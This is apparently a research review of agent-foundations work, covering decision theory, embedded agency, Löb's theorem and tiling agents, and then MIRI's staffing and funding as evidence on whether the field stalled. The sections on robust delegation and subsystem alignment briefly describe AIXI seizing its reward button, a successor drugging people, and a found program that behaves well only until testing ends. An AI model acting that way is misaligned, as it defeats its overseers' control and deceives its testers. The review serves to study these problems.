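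*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) pointed out that FDT's adherents would do badly under a government that tortured them. A commenter replied that one can invent such a world for any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had already set such cases aside as unfair, but had not formally defined fairness. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) concluded that the debate was at an impasse and suggested presenting the disputed choices as cooperation with one's past self.

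### Which problems moved

By 2023, Dai himself was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, and he had mostly stopped working on decision theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he listed seven open problems and wrote that, as far as he knew, none had a definitive solution and most were "wide open". He thought MIRI might have interested more academic philosophers if it had presented this line of work as evidence that decision theory was more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than presenting FDT as a clear advance.

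A longer list of problems can be progress if the new ones are more exact. One of Dai's problems describes a population of mostly UDT agents, with a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. They meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation pays each player $1,000,000 and mutual defection pays each $1,000, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. If 90% are UDT agents, they do best by cooperating and average $900,000, while the CDT agents defect and average $901,000. Anyone who claims that UDT agents get the most utility has to account for this result.

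The claim also became clearer. In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski defined UDT's standard as the highest expected utility according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything. This standard is exact in a single-player game tree and requires no logical counterfactuals there. Difficulties arise with several players or when agents are uncertain about logic.

Academic philosophers also took some notice. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. The title comes from a story in which Death, who predicts perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, the man can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. A CDT agent that expects to stay prefers to flee, but once it expects to flee, it prefers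 to stay. An FDT agent stays and saves the money, since Death will find it either way. The paper's publication shows that FDT could pass a philosophy journal's review, but the theory still relied on subjunctive dependence.

Researchers made more mathematical progress on program equilibrium, the study of games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Early work linked to MIRI used Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to construct programs that cooperate with each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cites that work and acknowledges funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, among others.

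*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses among eight programs. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium without the programs, but adding them produces 21 extreme equilibria, the basic ones from which one can build the rest. Sixteen lead to certain cooperation, one to cooperation with probability 11/18, and four to no cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players use DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

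These later results build on earlier ones, so this part of the field had not stalled. But they do not supply the missing definition. A player who chooses which program to submit is making an ordinary choice with ordinary consequences, so nobody has to suppose that a fixed program returns something other than its actual output.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) comes closer to the original question. It studies agents that treat their own deliberations as evidence about other agents that reason similarly. It defines a counterpart of the Nash equilibrium for these agents and proves that they converge to approximate versions of it if they initially give the truth some probability. The paper defends EDT-like reasoning for these agents, so it offers an alternative to logical counterfactuals rather than an account of them.

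Researchers also continued to use Newcomb's problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) works through realistic versions of it and defends taking both boxes, though it calls FDT an interesting alternative. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses Newcomb-like questions to measure how similarly two language models answer. Neither paper gives a theory of logical counterfactuals.

Researchers made little progress on defining logical counterfactuals between 2009 and 2023. Dai began with a placeholder, Yudkowsky and Soares asked for a graph, and Dai's 2023 list still included the question. Research on this one problem, which both theories depend on, can fairly be said to have stalled, at least during those years.

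A shortage of researchers may not explain the lack of a satisfactory account of impossible suppositions. Philosophers had written about them for decades (Yudkowsky and Soares cite work from 1974 onwards), and their much larger discipline had not produced a satisfactory account either. Philosophers had mostly not worked on the narrower question of how a prediction would change if the predicted algorithm had a different output, which Yudkowsky and Soares thought might be easier. More people working on that question might have helped, but the record in philosophy gives little reason to expect it.

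## Embedded agency and the problem of self-trust

Logical counterfactuals are hard to define because the agent is part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace most of their open questions about agents to this fact. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He acts only through the controller, sees only the screen, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is an embedded agent. She has no controller or screen, her head is too small to hold a full model of her world, and she can alter herself, just as other things can alter her.

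### The agent outside the world

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard formal model of an agent like Alexei. At each step, AIXI sends its environment an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that could be producing these responses. It weights a program ℓ bits long by 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under the programs that fit everything it has seen so far.

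AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI counts as rational only because it is much bigger than its world. An embedded agent cannot be bigger than the world it is part of, so it faces some problems that AIXI does not. They do not object that nobody can run AIXI, since a theory can explain something without being practical.

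### Four problems

Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four overlapping problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

In decision theory, the difficulty is evaluating actions the agent will not take. The probability of an outcome given some action is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of the action. If Emmy knows she will not take the action, this is zero divided by zero. She could avoid the zero by sometimes acting at random, but then she may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose she applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. She might get away with stealing on a random impulse, because nobody could have predicted it. Emmy would conclude that stealing is profitable, although the interviewer would not have hired her if she had been disposed to steal.

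An embedded world-model has to describe a world that contains the model. A map of an unfinished road cannot be accurate if the builders will see it and then build something else. A related problem arises in ordinary Bayesian learning, where the learner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in. If the true world is not on the list, the learner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad. An agent much smaller than the world cannot put an exact description of that world on its list.

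Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor that still pursues the original agent's goals. Programmers who cannot write down what they want might give AIXI a reward whenever they press a button, but AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button. A successor that tried to satisfy people's preferences might give them a drug that makes them want only the drug. One partial remedy is to optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer draws an action at random from the best-looking fraction f of a distribution that people trust. If the average error in judging actions from the whole distribution is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. With an average error of $1 and the top 1% of actions, that limit is $100. Someone still has to supply the trusted distribution, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one when it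 rewrites itself.

Subsystem alignment concerns conflicts inside an agent. A search through many programs may find one that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only until testing ends. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this risk in detail in 2019. In Demski and Garrabrant's simplified example, a search has to find a program that always prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Testers can watch the output but cannot understand the code. The longest time that a program of length L can print 1 before its first 0 grows faster than any computable function of L, so testers cannot calculate how long to watch.

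### Löb's theorem and the successor

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that an agent that relies on logical proof would need to prove that whatever its successor concludes will be true in order to trust it. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules out such a proof if the agent and its successor use the same proof system.

The theorem applies to systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic. If □P stands for "the system proves P", the theorem is:

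□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. This is surprising because it seems that a sound system should accept that statement for every P. Instead, it can prove the statement only for sentences that it also proves outright. A system that proved it for every sentence would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the consequences for an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose the agent takes an action only after proving that it is safe, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. It might reason as follows:

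1. The successor will take action b only if the system proves that b is safe.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to conclude that b really will be safe.
3. It therefore needs to prove "if the system proves that b is safe, then b is safe", which has the form □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves this only if it also proves that b is safe.

The agent can therefore approve only actions that it could prove safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor. It may be able to prove that a weaker proof system is sound and trust a successor that uses it, but that successor would then need an even weaker system for its own successor. The same obstacle arises when the agent considers its future self. Researchers say that a design "tiles" if an agent with that design would choose to build successors with the same design, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

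Trusting without a reason is no better, because an agent that assumes its later selves will do a task can put it off forever, confident each day that it will do it later. Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results so far avoided both difficulties only for limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one.

### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that only has to choose between $5 and $10. The agent wants as much money as possible, and knows its own program and its world's program. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without finding one, it takes the $10.

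If this agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose the system proves P. The agent then finds a proof and takes the $5.
2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" sentence counts as true when its first part is false, so the second half of P is also true.
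4. Therefore, if the system proves P, then P is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

None of these steps contains a mistake. P sounds false but is true, because the agent never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking longer does not help the agent, since a long search leads it to the proof.

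Adding a little uncertainty often fails too. Suppose an agent is confident that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines that its circuits are damaged and that the damage causes other harm. It may go left for that reason alone, even if going right is better.

People do not have this trouble with banknotes, so human decision-making must involve something the formal account lacks. But it is much less clear which failures of a real AI system a better account would prevent. Demski and Garrabrant say they are not trying to connect these puzzles directly to particular failures. They think the puzzles show that the basic concepts of agency are wrong, and that future developers would be in a bad position if they still relied on those concepts. This is a reasonable case for research, but gives little guidance on which puzzles matter most.

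### Agents that predict each other

If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation finishes. Game theory avoids this by describing an equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. But describing an equilibrium does not explain how the players could learn what to expect. The grain of truth problem is to find starting beliefs under which each player gives some probability to how the others actually behave.

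Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a solution in 2015. A program can query a reflective oracle about whether a program T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if T also queries the oracle. The answer is yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If it is exactly p, or T might never finish, the answer may be random.

The random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than a half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle usually answered yes, the program would usually output 0, so yes would be wrong. Usually answering no would fail in the same way. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time.

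*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. The paper also showed that reflective oracles cannot be used to decide whether an arbitrary program will halt, because their random answers remove too much information.

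A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about other agents as ordinary parts of its environment. But such agents still need unlimited computing power, and the oracle does not solve the problem of self-trust. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a late 2024 call for help with research on tiling, Demski compared the oracle to prophecy because programs can look ahead to each other's outputs. Looking ahead in this way does not cover Vingean reflection, in which the successor is too smart to predict.

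Researchers returned to reflective oracles in 2025. The simpler definition in the 2016 paper covered only programs that output two symbols and was hard to extend. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, proves that limit-computable reflective oracles also exist for larger alphabets. The extension is technical but useful, because players in most games have more than two moves.

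*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a predictor that can reason consistently about worlds containing other agents that use the same predictor. An agent that uses it predicts its own actions as well as its observations, whereas AIXI predicts only what its environment will return. Predicting its own actions makes the agent's predictions more accurate on average when there are similar agents in its environment. The paper presents this kind of agent as a theoretical model of current AI agents built on foundation models, which also predict both actions and observations.

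### Drawing the boundary

A reflective oracle does not help an agent identify which part of the world is itself, a problem Garrabrant addressed in 2020 with Cartesian frames. A frame consists of a set of possible ways for the agent to be, a set of possible ways for its environment to be, and a rule that assigns a possible world to every pair. The same worlds allow many frames. One might treat a person as the agent, and another might treat the person's employer as the agent.

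Frames allow exact definitions of control and observation. An agent controls an event if one of its rows guarantees the event and another prevents it. It observes an event if, for any two rows, it also has a row that matches one of them in worlds where the event happens and the other in worlds where it doesn't. So no agent can both control and observe the same event. If it could, it would have a row that matches the preventing row in worlds where the event happens and the guaranteeing row in worlds where it doesn't, which is impossible.

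Cartesian frames therefore define what an agent can do and know once someone has drawn the boundary between agent and environment, but they do not determine where to draw it. They also assume a resulting world for every pair of agent and environment options, including pairs with options the agent will never choose, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem lacks this information about the option it doesn't choose.

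In 2021 Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, which describe a finite set of worlds as all the combinations of some basic factors, just as the 36 results of rolling two dice are all the combinations of two numbers. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Researchers can therefore draw conclusions about order in time from facts about independence.

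Suppose X is a bit that equals 1 in 80% of cases, and Y is a copy of X with a 10% chance of error. With a causal graph of only X and Y, one cannot infer from independence alone which came first. Finite factored sets also allow one to consider a third variable, D, which is whether X and Y differ. They differ with a probability of 10% whatever X is, so D is independent of X. But D depends on Y, because the probability that they differ is about 31% when Y is 0 and 3% when Y is 1.

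If the independence of X and D is not a coincidence, their histories share no factors. X can be worked out from Y and D, so every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or D. None is in D's, so all of them are in Y's. By the same reasoning, Y's history also contains D's factors, which X's history lacks, so X came before Y.

Garrabrant and several colleagues developed this approach further in 2024 with factored space models, an alternative to causal graphs for when some variables are exact functions of others, as an object's position may be of the pixels in a picture. This is progress on another problem from *Embedded Agency*, how to relate a description in terms of tables and chairs to a more detailed one. Neither theory includes an agent that learns or chooses, so neither advances decision theory or the work on self-trust.

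### Learning without a complete model

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set H of probability distributions, and the agent judges an action a by its worst case within the set:

V(a) = the minimum, over p in H, of the expected utility of a under p.

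For example, a hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit in a stream is 0, with no claim about the odd-numbered bits. An agent that accepts it will bet on the even-numbered bits but not on the odd-numbered ones. The hypothesis can be true even if the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. In suitable settings, an agent can learn to do about as well as a true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case.

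The theory therefore gives guarantees for a learner with no complete model of the world, but the learner is extremely cautious wherever its hypothesis is vague. In this example, even if the odd-numbered bits are usually 1, the agent may turn down a favourable bet on them until it finds a better hypothesis. The theory may also help with self-trust. Demski suggested in *Seeking Collaborators* that it offers insight into making strategies like quantilization tile.

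### Tiling without proofs

In the same document, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and still did. He attributed this partly to how soon people expect powerful AI, because tiling results were still far from offering practical advice. In a reply to a comment, he added that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results using probabilities seemed strong enough.

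Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not use this to prove that any agent tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) set out to use it for such a proof. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. This covers an AI's trust in its later self, a person deciding whether to trust an AI, and an AI that has to let people correct it.

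Their agents follow UDT. The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to, then acts exactly as the rewired robot would have. If the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, both policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewire itself. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, leaving no later decision for it to trust.

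Their main theorem is about an agent that chooses one response at a time, without knowing exactly what it will choose in other situations. Suppose it could modify itself to force some action in another situation. The proof compares four possibilities, each at least as good as the one before it:

1. The agent modifies itself to force the action.
2. It leaves itself alone and happens to take that action anyway.
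3. It leaves itself alone and takes the best actions in both situations.
4. It leaves itself alone, chooses its best response now, and does whatever its decision rule selects in the other situation.

The modification is therefore never strictly better. But an indifferent agent could still modify itself, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's safeguards will last.

The step from the third possibility to the fourth needs the strongest assumption. The agent may not know which action its rule will select, but it must value that action at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They concede that this comes close to requiring the agent to predict its successor. They also assume that a modification changes only one response and cannot force further modifications, and that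 the agent's separate choices do not interfere with each other. They describe all their results as sketches.

Agents with limited computing power remain a problem for UDT. An agent following UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to under its earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues use a version of counterfactual mugging to show what they want instead. The agent sees several practice tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and may then have to give up $10 on heads for the chance of $100 on tails. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing these tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every set of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. They want an agent to likewise use what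 it learns from further thought whenever doing so helps it. They do not yet know how to define this, because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent has only been thinking.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on the theorem by weakening the assumption about the chess move. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, then by the same series of comparisons, a modification can seem better by at most ε. This step is easy to check. The manuscript then uses Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded rationality to argue that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. That longer argument needs further assumptions about how the agent's choices interact, and it deserves caution until other researchers have checked it.

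Demski also prepared for another theorem in *Coherent Care*, where he acknowledged a drawback of UDT. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory can work from its current beliefs, but one that follows UDT also needs a prior. This is a minor drawback for an idealised agent that already has a prior, but it may be a major one when a person and an AI need to trust each other and do not describe the world with the same concepts.

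### Where the problems stand

| Problem | Best result | Date | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | Logical induction | 2016 | How long an agent needs to reach good beliefs |
| Logical counterfactuals | No accepted definition | – | What would follow if an algorithm gave another output |
| Agents that model each other | Limit-computable reflective oracles | 2016, extended in 2025 | Agents with limited computing power |
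| Boundary between agent and world | Cartesian frames | 2020 | Which boundary to draw |
| Models at several levels of detail | Factored space models | 2024 | How an agent would learn and use them |
| Worlds too large to model | Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | Excessive caution, and the cost of computation |
| Self-trust | Tiling theorems for UDT | 2025 | Agents uncertain about their own computations |
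| Subsystem alignment | Detailed description by Hubinger and colleagues | 2019 | A guarantee that a search will not produce a harmful optimiser |

Research on embedded world-models did not stall, although its best theories still describe idealised agents. Garrabrant's work on finite factored sets led to factored space models within about three years, and other researchers were extending the 2016 results on reflective oracles nine years later.

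The record on self-trust is much thinner. The 2025 theorems came twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, and Demski and colleagues knew of no earlier published tiling theorem for UDT. Researchers may have done more than the published record shows. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions many unpublished results and ideas, and a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents based on logical induction. But researchers elsewhere can hardly build on unpublished results.

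Work on self-trust therefore fits the definition of a stall for most of that period. This matters because the field began with the aim of building systems that stay safe as they improve. The 2025 theorems and the attempts to extend them suggest that work has restarted, but it still depends heavily on one researcher.

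## Critical mass and the number of researchers

The claim's second premise is that the whole field was as precarious as the work on self-trust because it never reached critical mass. People use "critical mass" to mean at least three things, none of which guarantees the others: that a research group is large enough for its members to do good work, that a field attracts newcomers faster than it loses people, and that a field could survive the loss of its main sponsor.

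### How large a group needs to be

*Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) estimates critical masses for about two dozen academic subjects. It uses the results of Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which experts graded the research that each university submitted in each subject. It scores each group's quality as the percentage of its work graded world-leading, plus three-sevenths of the percentage graded internationally excellent and one-seventh of the percentage graded internationally recognised.

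In their model, a group's strength comes partly from its members and partly from the pairs of members who work with each other. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45. If a is the average strength of a member and b the average value of a pair, the group's total strength is:

S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2

Quality is strength per person, S/N, and it rises linearly as the group grows. But nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues, so above some size N_c the group splits into subgroups, and quality rises more slowly or levels off.

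Kenna and Berche then asked where one more researcher would do the most good. Suppose the quality of a group of N researchers is 20 + 2N up to twelve members and stays at 44 in larger groups. A newcomer adds 44 to the total strength of a large group. The fourth member of a small group adds only 34, because the newcomer has few colleagues to help, but the tenth adds 58. Small and large groups benefit equally from a newcomer when the small group is at half the breakpoint, N_c, so they defined critical mass as N_k = N_c/2. They consider groups below this size vulnerable in the long run.

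| Subject | Groups in the data | Estimated critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or less |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 |
| Computer science | 81 | 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6 |

Computer science has three estimates because three breakpoints fitted the data about equally well. Kenna and Berche took this as a sign that the subject combines several kinds of work. The data for pure mathematics showed no breakpoint, and quality rose only gently with group size. Because the smallest group had four members, Kenna and Berche inferred that the breakpoint was at or below four and the critical mass at or below two. The data included no groups of one or two, so they can't show how such groups fare, but the estimate is consistent with the fact that most pure mathematics papers have one or two authors.

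Agent foundations is somewhere between pure mathematics, philosophy and theoretical computer science, so a group of two to ten people might be large enough by this measure.

The estimates should be treated with some caution. Good groups attract staff and money, so quality may produce size as well as the reverse. Kenna and Berche rejected this as the main explanation because it would not produce a breakpoint, which is a reasonable but indirect argument. Their data also cover only groups that existed in one year, so they do not show whether groups below critical mass died out. *Academic research groups* (2015), a follow-up to their work, acknowledges that several citation-based studies found no evidence of a critical mass.

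The figures are also hard to apply to a whole field. *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) defines a group as the researchers whom one university submitted in one subject. A pure mathematician who works alone at a university still has colleagues elsewhere who read, referee and extend the work. In the model, the benefit of these contacts is part of the mathematician's own strength. So even if two people are enough for a pure mathematics department, a branch of mathematics may need more.

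### How a field gains people

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, modelled scientific ideas as if they were infections. The simplest version divides a population of N people into S who might take up the idea, I who are using it, and R who have stopped. The number of users changes at this rate:

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

Here β is the rate at which a user passes on the idea, γ is the rate at which users lose interest, and μ is the rate at which people leave the population. If almost everyone is still open to the idea, each user passes it on to an average of R₀ = β/(γ + μ) others before stopping. The idea spreads if R₀ is above one and dies out if R₀ is below one.

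Bettencourt and colleagues tested the model on Feynman diagrams, a calculation method physicists began using in the late 1940s. They counted users by going through physics journals page by page, because many authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams. In the simplest model, their average estimates of R₀ were 6.8 for the United States, 16.9 for Japan and 6.1 for the Soviet Union. These figures are rough, since the single best fit for Japan gave 49.6.

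More than 80% of the early users in each country were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, because most older physicists did not learn the new method. This suggests that agent foundations, which had few doctoral students, would have had trouble spreading its ideas.

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, applied a similar model to six fields. They added an apprenticeship period, which they estimated at 1.4 to 5 years, and calculated R₀ as β/γ. Their R₀ estimates ranged from 1.9 for research on prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease, to 64 for cosmological inflation, a theory of the early universe. But all six fields had already attracted many researchers, so the study cannot show how a failing field differs from a young one.

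The threshold in these models is a rate of recruitment, not a number of people. A field with an R₀ of 2 can grow from a single researcher, while one with an R₀ of 0.8 will die out even if it starts with a thousand. The rate depends on how much of the population is open to the idea. If only 40% are, a researcher who would otherwise have recruited two others recruits only 0.8 on average. Sceptics can stop an idea in this way. In the early 1950s, for example, the physicist Lev Landau refused to allow discussion of Feynman diagrams at his influential seminar in Moscow.

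The 2008 study also compared the number of new authors each year with the number of new papers:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

For cosmological inflation, α was 1.28, so twice as many new authors went with about 2.4 times as many papers. For prions, α was only 0.78, so twice as many new authors went with about 1.7 times as many. The inflation figure is encouraging for anyone who thinks a theoretical field benefits from more people, but paper counts do not measure how many papers solved a central problem.

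Quantum computing, a useful comparison for agent foundations, grew very slowly for more than twenty years. It then grew quickly in the 1990s, when researchers discovered quantum algorithms that were much faster than ordinary ones and began to demonstrate them in experiments. Bettencourt and colleagues had to start recruitment in their model in 1990 to fit this history. A small field can therefore survive for decades and grow once it has results to show. This fits the possibility that slow progress kept agent foundations small, rather than its small size slowing its progress.

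### When the number of people matters

A model has a critical number of people only if researchers find recruitment easier when there are more of them. Bettencourt and colleagues suggested such a link as a possible extension of their 2008 model. The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for agent foundations:

yearly growth = 0.3N(N/15 − 1)(1 − N/100)

With ten researchers, growth is 0.3 × 10 × (−1/3) × 0.9, so the field loses about 0.9 people a year. With twenty, it is 0.3 × 20 × (1/3) × 0.8, so the field gains about 1.6. A field of exactly fifteen stays the same size, a smaller one shrinks towards zero, and a larger one grows towards a hundred.

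Dividing by N and multiplying out the brackets gives the growth per researcher:

−0.3 + 0.023N − 0.0002N²

The first term means that three in ten researchers leave each year. The second means that the number of newcomers each researcher recruits per year rises by 0.023 for every person in the field, perhaps because a larger field has more supervisors, seminars and employers. The last term represents crowding as jobs and suitable recruits run out.

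The threshold exists because recruitment per researcher starts below the rate of leaving and rises with the size of the field. If recruitment per researcher were constant, there would be no critical number. The field would grow from any starting size if each researcher recruited 0.4 people a year, and would always shrink if each recruited 0.2.

A sponsor can carry a field over the threshold. In this example, a field with fewer than fifteen researchers loses at most about 1.04 people a year, so a sponsor who paid for two additional newcomers each year would make it grow from any size. If the sponsor left when there were fourteen researchers, the field would begin to shrink and could die out. If the sponsor stayed a few years longer, until there were twenty, the field would continue to grow after the sponsor left.

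Nobody can calculate the actual threshold from this formula. Whether agent foundations had a threshold depends on whether each additional researcher made the next one easier to recruit, and the available counts are too small to show whether that happened.

### Researchers at MIRI

MIRI had one full-time researcher at the end of 2013. In its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the total to 20. That implies about eleven at the end of 2017. One of the 20 was on a six-month trial. MIRI planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021, but it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that compiles nonprofit records, lists 32 employees for 2022, including some who were not researchers.

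Most of this growth was not for agent foundations. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) explains that the institute wanted to grow quickly because its engineering-heavy directions would "benefit a lot more from a larger team" and needed skills that were easier to hire for. One of MIRI's three new research staff in 2018 was Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. MIRI also ran eight workshops that year for computer scientists and programmers.

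The review credits twelve named people with that year's public work on agent foundations. It describes three, Garrabrant, Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, as MIRI researchers. The others were Sam Eisenstat, two research associates, three interns (one of whom was also a contractor) and three outside collaborators.

The names also give a rough headcount for each topic:

| Topic in 2018 | People named | Who they were |
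|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 4 | Appel, Demski, Garrabrant, Mennen |
| Embedded world-models | 4 | Appel, Benson-Tilsen, Demski, Eisenstat |
| Robust delegation | 6 | Armstrong, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Kosoy, Mennen |
| Subsystem alignment | 5 | Garrabrant, Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik, Skalse |

These figures add up to 19 because several people worked on more than one topic. Demski and Garrabrant each appear three times, so losing either would have affected most of the programme.

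Plausibly, four to seven of MIRI's 20 research staff worked mainly on agent foundations around the beginning of 2020. The lower figure counts Garrabrant, Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat, and the higher one adds three others who may have done so but whose work was private. The true number could be outside this range because MIRI kept most of its research private, its staff could change topics, and someone who published nothing in a given year may still have been working on agent foundations full-time.

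### Researchers elsewhere

MIRI's associates did some of their most relevant work outside its offices. Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Ramana Kumar, who wrote with Garrabrant in 2019 about AI systems that do not model people, was at DeepMind. Oesterheld and Conitzer worked on bounded rationality at Carnegie Mellon, and others, such as Wei Dai, worked independently. Many of these people also did other research, so counting each as a full-time researcher would overstate the field's size.

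In any year from 2014 to mid-2024, probably between five and twenty people spent most of their working time on agent foundations in the narrow sense. Several dozen others contributed a paper, a workshop result or a series of posts. These estimates are based on names and affiliations, and they depend on how the field is defined.

There was no obvious shortage of interest. In 2018, more than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer programme that MIRI helped to run, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. MIRI described the 2018 programme as more mathematical than the previous one, and participants produced many new analyses at the end of it. But applying for two and a half weeks of free study is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career. These people needed jobs to stay in the field, and MIRI was mostly hiring engineers.

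### Money

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a record of the institute's tax filings, gives the following figures in millions of dollars:

| Year | Spending | Contributions | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 2014 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2016 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2017 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
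| 2019 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 6.8 | 25.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 19.7 |

MIRI spent about $5.1 million from 2013 to 2016, when agent foundations was its main research programme. In those years, its researchers developed logical induction and reflective oracles. MIRI spent nearly four times as much from 2017 to 2020, but on several programmes. If agent foundations received money in proportion to its estimated number of researchers, its share of the 2019 budget was between $1.2 million and $2.1 million, roughly what the whole institute had spent annually in the middle of the decade.

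The larger budget did not obviously speed up the published work. Garrabrant had predicted MIRI's 2018 progress in five categories of agent foundations research. He judged the published progress to be less than predicted in three categories and as predicted in the other two. MIRI warned against treating this as a measure of its overall progress, because more of its research had remained private than Garrabrant expected.

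Much of the money came from a few sources. The largest regular one was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organisation:

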